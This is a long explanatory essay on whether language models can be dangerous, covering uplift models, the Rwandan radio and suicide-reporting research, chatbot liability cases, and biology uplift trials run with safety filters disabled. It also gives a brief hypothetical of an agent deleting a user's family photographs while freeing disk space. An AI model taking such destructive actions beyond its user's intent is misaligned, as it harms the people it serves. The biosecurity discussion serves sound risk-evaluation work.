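# Can a system that only writes text be dangerous?

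## What is a text-generating system, and what would make one dangerous?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and answer questions. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether a program like this can be gravely dangerous. Their disagreement is largely about what happens after the text is written, because text does no damage until somebody believes it or acts on it, or until a computer runs it.

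### How a language model writes

The program reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", where a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The model then predicts again from the longer text, so each new token depends on the question and the answer so far (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Because each round adds one token, a page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

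The model learns the fact about Berlin from text during pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a procedure in which the training software gives the model a passage without its last word, then compares the model's prediction with the actual word. No human has to mark the answers, because the text contains them. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error, and repeats the process with another passage. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The procedure is the same for every subject,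 so the model learns something from chemistry textbooks, sales letters and computer programs alike.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or gives it a particular skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods as further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on the preferences of human raters or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers also use post-training to make assistants decline certain requests.

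How much post-training adds is unsettled. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) takes the view, based on earlier research, that a model acquires many of its capabilities in pre-training and that common post-training mainly raises the chance of a useful answer on the first try. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before answering. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since getting an answer in one try instead of fifty is a large improvement for the user. But if a model already has a capability after pre-training, training it to refuse a request probably doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

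A model is a file of numbers, and somebody has to build a system around it before anyone can use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other software. A chatbot shows its text to a person, and nothing more happens until the person types again. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and some of the text it writes is sent to a computer as commands. When the model writes a command in the agreed form, the software around it runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then continues predicting tokens from there, and may write another command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by the abilities this arrangement makes possible, as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with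 many steps and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The boundary between chatbots and agents is not sharp, since a chatbot that searches the web is already issuing a few commands.

### Danger, harm and risk

A danger, which safety engineers call a hazard, is something that could cause injury, loss or damage. Harm is the injury, loss or damage that results. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as defined in the vocabulary of the standards body for electrical technology, IEC (2013). EFSA's *Hazard vs. risk*, a guide from the European Union's food safety agency, gives the example of a poisonous mushroom, which is a hazard in the woods but only a risk if someone eats it. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, from the Irish workplace regulator, adds that a physical barrier minimises the risk but leaves the hazard in place. So a model could be dangerous and yet pose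 little risk if enough barriers prevent it from causing harm.

EFSA defines risk as the likelihood of harm, without severity. HSA starts from a similar definition but also grades a risk by how bad the harm could be. For example, it always rates exposure to airborne asbestos as high risk, because a single exposure may cause a fatal lung disease. Severity has to count for language models too, because the most serious claims about them concern events that are improbable but would do enormous harm. An event that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a type of accident that kills ten people every year. Yet there is about a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without the rare event. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against such a risk, because the record would probably be clean whether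 or not the danger existed.

### Three routes from text to harm

Text can cause harm by giving instructions that a reader follows. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to replace a light fitting, the answer omits the step of switching off the power, and he gets a shock. Misuse, in which a person turns to a model for a harmful purpose, works the same way, except that the harm comes from a correct answer. In both cases the reader decides whether to act and has to do the physical work. He also needs materials and often skill, and other people may refuse to sell him what he lacks. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because an attacker still has to find a laboratory and dangerous materials.

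Text can also persuade. For example, a series of friendly, confident messages might convince a retired man to put his savings into a worthless scheme. He makes the decision himself, but the messages have influenced it, so having the final say protects him less than it would protect someone who already had a settled purpose and only wanted directions. It also matters how the messages convinced him, because persuasion in the strict sense gives people reasons they can inspect, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their judgement.

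A computer can also carry out the text. Suppose a woman asks an agent to free up space on her laptop. The agent writes a command that deletes a folder of family photographs, and the laptop runs it without a person deciding at that moment whether it should. The human decisions came earlier, when a developer gave the program access to files and the user switched it on. A designer can make the agent ask for approval before it deletes anything, but this slows the agent down, and a user who has approved forty harmless requests may not read the next one.

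One event can involve several of these routes. If an agent writes and sends a fraudulent e-mail, a computer does the sending, but the fraud succeeds only if a person believes the message and pays.

### Uplift

Much of what a chatbot can explain, a library or a search engine can explain too. The size of the danger thus depends on a comparison. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the idea to harm: what counts is "the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm" beyond what conventional tools already allow. As a yearly sum:

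added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × severity

This simplifies a model by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They let the chance of success vary with the time an attacker puts in, and average it over the times different attackers would be willing to spend. Here, a single chance stands for that average.

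Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year attempt a certain fraud, 1 per cent succeed without a model and 3 per cent with one, and each success costs the victims $50,000. The added harm is 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) × $50,000, or $100,000 a year.

That calculation holds the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues do, and they warn that some of their assumptions are false. A model may tempt people who would otherwise never have begun. If attempts double to 200, the total harm with the model is 200 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $300,000, against 100 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $50,000 without it. The added harm is now $250,000, of which $100,000 comes from the original hundred succeeding more often and $150,000 from the newcomers. Attempts count even if the model makes nobody more capable: with the chance of success stuck at 1 per cent, the second hundred fraudsters still cost their victims another $50,000.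 When attempts change, then, the formula has to become

added harm = severity × (attempts with the model × chance with it − attempts without × chance without)

and if the model also makes each success worse, severity needs two values as well.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses a longer chain of six quantities. The chain runs from the number of people with the resources and the intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A test showing that a model can answer hard biology questions informs only part of that chain, so its result is not by itself an estimate of risk. Uplift experiments, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, also inform only part of it. They estimate the chances of success, but estimating the number of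 attempts and their severity requires other methods.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. In the fraud example the ratio is 3. A ratio allows comparison between very different tasks, but it does not show the scale of the change. A rise from one in a million to three in a million also gives a ratio of 3, yet with 100 attempts at $50,000 each it adds ten dollars a year. When the unaided chance is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that an impossible act has become possible. The difference between performance with and without the model remains finite, and may be small or large.

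How much risk a model adds also depends heavily on what "without the model" means. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. If ten companies release equally capable models one after another, the tenth may add no risk beyond that of the models already on sale, even though the ten together may add a great deal compared with a world that has only search engines. The tenth company needs the first comparison to decide whether to release its model, while anyone judging how dangerous the technology is needs the second.

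The formula fits instruction most naturally. For persuasion, an attempt might be one conversation, and for an agent, one run of a program. The number of these attempts can be very high because each takes almost no human time.

### What the two sides hold

People who see grave danger point to how much of human life depends on text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that "Any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text could be augmented" by powerful models, since many such activities had been limited by the number of people who could write well enough. A model eases that limit. It can coach a beginner patiently, write to a million people separately and, as an agent, act without a human accomplice who might back out. Where one success could kill thousands, even a slight rise in the chance of success, or in the number of people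 who try, is serious. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime.

People who think the danger is overstated ask how much risk the model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which covers models that anyone can download, recommends that analysts set out the risk that exists without the model, and the defences already in place, before they count any risk as new. Harmful instructions, propaganda and malicious software all existed before chatbots. These critics argue that would-be attackers usually fail because they lack materials, practical skill or resolve, or because other people are vigilant, and that better prose does little to change this. Readers also have their own opinions and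 get information from many other sources, which limits how far a text can persuade them. An agent can use only the access that somebody gave it, and that person can take the access away. Some critics add that the fear depends on mistaking a text predictor for a mind with aims. They can also cite the evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. Finally, if analysts may calculate risk by multiplying a vast, imagined severity by a probability that nobody has measured, they can justify almost any degree of alarm.

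## Is it more like a weapon or more like a writer?

People who disagree about language models often argue by comparison. If a model is like a weapon, governments may reasonably restrict who can have one and hold its maker to safety standards. If it is like a writer, its output is speech, readers are free to ignore it, and restricting it looks like censorship. People can easily accept the rules that a comparison implies without checking how well the comparison fits.

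| | Weapon | Writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | None | Yes | Disputed |
| How harm happens | Directly, to a body | Through readers' choices | Through readers' choices, or through a computer that runs the text |
| Needs a user | Yes | No | Yes, though an agent may need one only at the start |
| Who answers for harm | The user, sometimes the maker | The writer, sometimes the publisher | The user or the developer; the law is unsettled |
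| Supply | One object, one user at a time | One person, a few pages a day | As many copies as there are computers to run them |
| Fit to the reader | None | Usually one text for many readers | A new reply to each message |

A model is like a weapon in that it can serve whoever uses it and nobody can punish it afterwards, and like a writer in that it works with words. Neither comparison fits ordinary use well. Most people use chatbots for letters and homework, so a van or a kitchen knife is a closer physical comparison than a rifle. A developer can also train a model to decline some requests, which a gunsmith can't do with a gun.

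Both comparisons miss how much text a system can produce and how closely it can tailor that text to each reader. If a writer spent ten minutes on each of a million personal letters, the job would take her about 83 working years. A company with enough computers could produce them in days. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the reader has just typed, so it can correct someone who has misunderstood a step in its instructions, which a book can't do. In this respect it is more like a private tutor or a con artist than an author.

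Legal responsibility for a model's text is also harder to assign. When a newspaper prints a libel, a reporter chose the sentence and an editor approved it. When a chatbot produces one, nobody at the developer chose or read the sentence, and the user who prompted it did not write it. A court has to work out who, if anyone, is responsible.

### What words do and what they bring about

One reason to doubt that a text generator can be dangerous is that it doesn't mean anything by what it writes. A distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin helps to test this. *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) separates what a speaker does in saying something (the illocutionary act) from what she brings about by saying it (the perlocutionary act). A manager who says "You are dismissed" dismisses an employee in saying the words. By saying them she may also enrage him, frighten his colleagues or start a strike.

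The dismissal depends on convention and on the manager's position. If a passing stranger says the same words, nobody loses a job. The further effects require neither such a position nor an intention, since a careless remark can start a panic. So a chatbot's text may have effects even if the chatbot means nothing by it, and whether or not philosophers agree that it really promises or warns. If its answer convinces a man that his chest pain is nothing and he stays at home, he is in as much trouble as if a doctor had sincerely told him so.

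Text can cause harm even when every word of it is true. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds. A detailed bomb design is a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no details, because learning that something is possible may be enough to start people working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts matter, so that others no longer have to guess. A template hazard is an example that others imitate.

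The attention hazard weakens a common defence of chatbots, that everything they know is already on the internet, because a model can still pick out the few relevant facts for someone who could not have recognised them. But Bostrom's category of information hazards is broad enough to include spoiling the end of a film, so an information hazard may pose very little risk. The category also leaves out falsehoods, though the best-known case of words contributing to mass killing involved many of them.

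### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Announcers on a popular radio station, RTLM, referred to Tutsi as cockroaches, called for their extermination and made clear that the new government would not punish the killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to estimate how many people joined the violence because of the station.

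He needed to compare villages that were alike except that some could hear the broadcasts. Rwanda's hills made this possible because they can block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. He used the positions of the two transmitters and a detailed terrain map to calculate how much of each of 1,065 villages had reception. He then compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception came largely from whether a hilltop was in the way. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, which was about 77,000 for organised attacks, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for other violent crimes.

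More people took part where reception was better. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, a typical difference between villages, went with 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio as such was not the cause. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, roughly 10 per cent of the total. For militia violence, he estimated that the broadcasts added 6,000 participants in the villages that received them and 16,000 in neighbouring villages. He suggested that the station won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

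The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which drew on a survey of 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators from 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them face to face. Straus also found that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme of the surviving broadcasts came later. He objected to the phrase "radio machete" because it treats the station as a weapon. He thought radio had real but marginal effects, in that it coordinated elites, showed who held power and spurred on some of the most violent men. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of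 the argument, reaches the same conclusion.

The timing evidence is thin because only four of the 34 broadcasts Straus had transcripts for are known to date from the month when most of the killing took place. The survey is more informative, but much of it is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If radio accounted for a tenth of participation, most perpetrators would truthfully deny that it had led them to take part. A man recruited by a militia leader would name the leader, even if RTLM had influenced that leader. Prisoners may also have lied, but it isn't clear whether this would understate or overstate radio's influence, since blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse.

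In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) disputes the estimate itself, arguing that a village's reception doesn't show whether its people listened. People carried radios to the fields, gathered where the signal was good and passed on what they had heard. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and tested how often the model correctly identified which of two villages had more perpetrators. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time with reception and 64.5 per cent without it. Danning, who worked for a free-speech organisation, accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect on particular killings.

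Danning's objections lower confidence in the 10 per cent figure but give little reason to think the true figure is zero. If reception is only a rough measure of listening, and the errors are random, the method will tend to underestimate the effect of listening. The errors could instead be systematic, and Danning suggests they could arise from where people chose to build their houses. The prediction test is a reason for caution, but a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence can easily add little to predictions when many stronger causes are at work. The most defensible reading is that the broadcasts drew in a minority of the perpetrators, perhaps tens of thousands of people, though the size of that minority is quite uncertain.

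A language model differs from RTLM in that RTLM had soldiers and militias behind its words. Government officials spoke on air, and listeners knew that Hutu who refused to take part might be killed as accomplices of the enemy. In Austin's terms, the broadcasts were partly orders, and they carried weight because of who gave them. A chatbot has no such authority. A government or militia could use a model to write its broadcasts, but Rwanda's extremists already had enough writers.

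### Suicide reporting and imitation

Reporters who write about suicides cannot force readers to act, and they rarely want anyone to imitate what they describe. But researchers have studied for fifty years whether such reports lead to further deaths. In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim doubted that imitation was common enough to affect a country's suicide rate. In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about suicide. He named this the Werther effect, after the hero of a novel by Goethe.

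Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed the later research on newspapers, television and film. Of the individual studies, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. A count like this gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* summarises a meta-analysis, which pools the figures from 20 studies. Suicides rose by 13 per cent in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent, as one would expect of a template hazard. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found that suicides in South Korea between 2005 and 2018 rose by an average of 16.4 per cent within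 a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide.

*A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* points to a weakness in much of this literature. Researchers choose which celebrities to study, and they may choose deaths already known for a visible rise in suicides afterward, which would inflate the average effect. It is also hard to separate the effect of the reporting from that of the death itself, since a beloved singer's fans would grieve however soberly newspapers covered it. Some of the protective results help with this problem because they come from newspaper strikes, when people still died by suicide but the stories stopped, and from periods after editors adopted guidelines on reporting suicides. The strikes and guidelines changed the coverage but not the underlying events, so a fall in suicides is some evidence that the coverage matters.

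Researchers have also proposed a Papageno effect, in which reports that show people coping with a crisis may lower the risk of suicide. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who decides not to kill himself after others talk to him. So the same medium, reaching the same public, may lead to deaths or prevent them, depending on what the text contains.

The suicide research is a better parallel to chatbots than the radio study in that it concerns ordinary text that nobody intended as a weapon. The text mainly affects vulnerable readers, but even a small percentage of a whole population can be many people. The research is a worse parallel in that it concerns news of real deaths, above all those of admired people. A chatbot's reply is not news of that kind, so evidence about chatbots and suicide has to come from studies of chatbots.

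### Where courts have drawn the line

Judges have had to decide when words are dangerous enough to restrict or punish, and the American cases are the most developed because the First Amendment protects speech so strongly. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal judge to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had put together from public sources and interviews. The judge accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. He temporarily banned it because wrongly allowing publication could be catastrophic. Some months later a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case. The judge was in effect asking how much uplift the article would provide, and banning it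 no longer served a purpose once the information was available elsewhere.

Most dangerous speech contains no secrets. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. An announcer who gives out a family's address while a militia is hunting for victims would probably meet that test. The test is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on the speaker's aims, and people disagree about what a model's aims are. The imminence requirement also excludes influence that builds up over months of conversation.

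A separate line of cases deals with instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had used. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar them from suing it for aiding the crime. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and it later settled. So a publisher can share responsibility for a crime that a reader freely chose to commit. But the ruling relied heavily on the concession about intent, and a developer that forbids criminal use and trains its model to refuse is in a different position.

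The mushroom case comes closest to ordinary chatbot errors. FIRE, an American free-speech group, recounts it in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* In 1988, two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued, arguing among other things that the book was a defective product, because a product's maker may be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, an appeals court ruled against them, partly out of concern that authors would stop writing about anything risky. But the court treated aeronautical charts as technical tools, like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a description has something in common with both the book and the compass.

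*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised this question about chatbots. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked for dismissal on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway declined and allowed claims that treat the app as a product to proceed, including claims against Google as the maker of a component. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that she found the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech.

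The ruling decided less than some headlines suggested. Conway was not prepared to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", as Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports, and she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that she was wrong to leave the matter in doubt. The users' right is perhaps the strongest argument for protecting chatbot output, because a person can have an interest in reading a text that no one meant, whether or not the model is a speaker.

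A higher court might have settled the point, but FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. In early 2026, Calvert reported in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the parties in Garcia and several similar suits were likely to settle. The order therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts need not follow.

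By autumn 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to FIRE. Several concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026,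 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Plaintiffs may try to avoid the speech question by suing over design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on the ground that design features had harmed a young user, regardless of the content she saw. On a social network, other people write the posts and the company designs the feed, so content and design are fairly easy to separate. In a chatbot, the training that makes the replies flattering or cautious also determines the words. If a court treats training as design, nearly everything a chatbot writes becomes a product feature, but if it treats the replies as speech, much of the design gains protection. FIRE adds that one system may serve as a search engine, a companion and an agent, and that the same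 rule may not suit all three.

None of these rulings measures danger. Courts protect much speech that they know may contribute to harm, because they think censorship would be worse, and a product can be dangerous without being legally defective.

### "Only an instrument"

OpenAI's legal argument about the criminal use of facts resembles the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". The slogan combines a claim about causes, a claim about blame and a conclusion. The claim about causes is that an instrument does nothing until a person decides to use it. That is true of a rifle, and of a chatbot that answers a question for someone who has already decided what to do. It is less true of text that helped someone decide, and it fits an agent badly, because an agent can issue commands without a person deciding on each one.

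Whoever decides to do harm is surely responsible for it, but that doesn't rule out someone else being responsible too. The contract killer in the Paladin case was fully guilty of three murders, and the families could still sue the company that had sold him the manual. How much blame a supplier deserves depends on what it knew, what it intended and what precautions it could have taken, so OpenAI's statement that it could not have known the gunman's plans is relevant.

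The conclusion that the instrument is not the problem does not follow from the other two claims. Suppose that 50 people in a city attack someone in a rage each year. If 2% of attacks with fists are fatal and 20% of attacks with guns are, about one person would die each year if the attackers all used fists, and about ten if they all used guns. The attackers make the same decision and bear the same kind of blame in both cases, but nine more people die. The Rwandan broadcasts also worked through people who chose to kill, and if Yanagizawa-Drott is even roughly right, fewer people would have made that choice without the station.

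A stronger defense of the slogan is that someone determined to do harm will find another way, so removing the instrument changes nothing. If so, the instrument adds no danger. But this depends on what substitutes are available, so it may be true of only some instruments. For instructions from a language model, we can test it by measuring uplift.

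## Does a language model help people make weapons more than a search engine does?

Researchers have studied this question mainly for biological weapons, because a disease that passes from person to person could kill far more people than a bomb. There is a serious argument that a model gives almost no help beyond what the open internet provides.

### "It is all on the internet already"

A language model learned its biology from text that people wrote. If it describes a known weapon correctly, the information was probably already in a journal, a textbook or an old government report, all of which a search engine can find. Someone prepared to spend a year on a mass killing can surely spend a few weeks reading, so taking away the chatbot would do little more than inconvenience him.

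Sceptics also argue that would-be attackers mostly lack tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. Reading about bicycles, for example, doesn't teach someone to ride one. Laboratory work requires a lot of this skill, which is why young scientists learn it by working beside someone more experienced. Biosecurity experts interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, as the kind of group that AI might help. But the cult's history also supports the sceptics, because its attempts to make biological weapons failed even though it had money and trained scientists.

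The argument is that whatever text can teach about weapons is already available, and that text can't teach the rest. If both claims hold, a machine that produces more text adds little, however clever it is.

### What a model adds to a list of search results

The first claim treats information that exists as if it were information that a particular person can find and use. A search engine returns pages that match a person's search terms, so he has to know the right terms, judge which pages to trust, and follow explanations meant for professionals. Suppose a man brews beer at home and a batch turns sour. A search gives him forum threads full of conflicting advice. A model can respond with questions about how he cleaned the equipment and how warm the room was, suggest the most likely cause, explain a term he doesn't know, and change its suggestion if he reports that the next batch went wrong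 too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* attributes the risk to this "reduced friction", because planning and troubleshooting become easier, faster and cheaper. Reducing friction matters if many people with bad intentions give up when they get stuck.

How much a model helps depends on whether its advice is right. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one, and beginners are the least able to notice. The comparison with search engines is also changing, because they now often show a model's summary above their results. To measure what models add, researchers have to block those summaries.

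Some working biologists dispute the second claim, about tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish muscle memory, knowledge spread across a team, and expert judgement that somebody could in principle write down but usually hasn't. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without. They accept that learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years and is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

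Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are common, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. Most of those people had teachers and equipment, so the numbers don't show what a person can learn alone from a screen. Outsiders can hardly check the claim about the simplest path either, because the proof would itself be an information hazard. Still, the two sides predict different results for beginners in a laboratory, and an experiment can test those predictions.

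### From written plans to a laboratory

The first experiments tested only written work. In 2024, the American research institute RAND had teams act as attackers and plan a biological attack with or without a language model. OpenAI gave biologists and students written tasks to do with or without GPT-4. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Both used models that are now long out of date, and written work doesn't test the hands-on skill that the argument from tacit knowledge depends on.

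Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone was given five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instruction, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team preregistered the trial, and its main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

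Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

### What nine successes can show

Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.79, so at face value the model made people about a fifth less likely to finish. But if one success had fallen in the other group, the count would have been five against four and the ratio 1.23. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could plausibly have moved the result. The textbook method for a ratio starts from the standard error of its logarithm:

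√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 gives about 1.28, and e to the power of 1.28 is about 3.6. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by 3.6 gives a range from about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all of the width comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on the number of successes. The range is wide because only nine of the trial's 153 participants succeeded.

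"No significant difference" is therefore consistent both with models giving no help (a ratio of 1) and with models doubling the success rate. If the true rates were 4 per cent with the internet and 8 per cent with a model, the internet group would still finish ahead in about one trial in ten. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial the size of theirs would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. They had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 per cent without a model and 40.4 per cent with one.

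The trial counts against the stronger claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, because 73 of the 77 people who had one did not finish.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.42. On their assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85 per cent probability that it is above 1. Their estimate for the central sequence of tasks was only 1.32, whereas compounding a gain of 1.42 over three tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. An analysis chosen after the results are in deserves less weight than a preregistered one, because the analysts have had more chances to find something, but several alternative statistical models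 gave broadly similar estimates.

Other results also suggest modest help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people in the model group than in the other group reached the step. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Its members were more likely to begin a task, which weakly suggests that models may increase the number of attempts as well as the chance of success, although starting a task in a paid study is very different from starting a crime.

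The completion rates themselves don't carry over to real attacks. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The trial offers some support to both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video seems to convey some of what written instructions can't. These results weaken the argument from tacit knowledge but support the claim that the internet already provides most of the help. But few participants completed the whole sequence, which suggests that a lack of practical skill stops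 most beginners at some point.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, questioned that last inference in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one task that began with choosing materials, a step participants could do entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly and 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded at the bench, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

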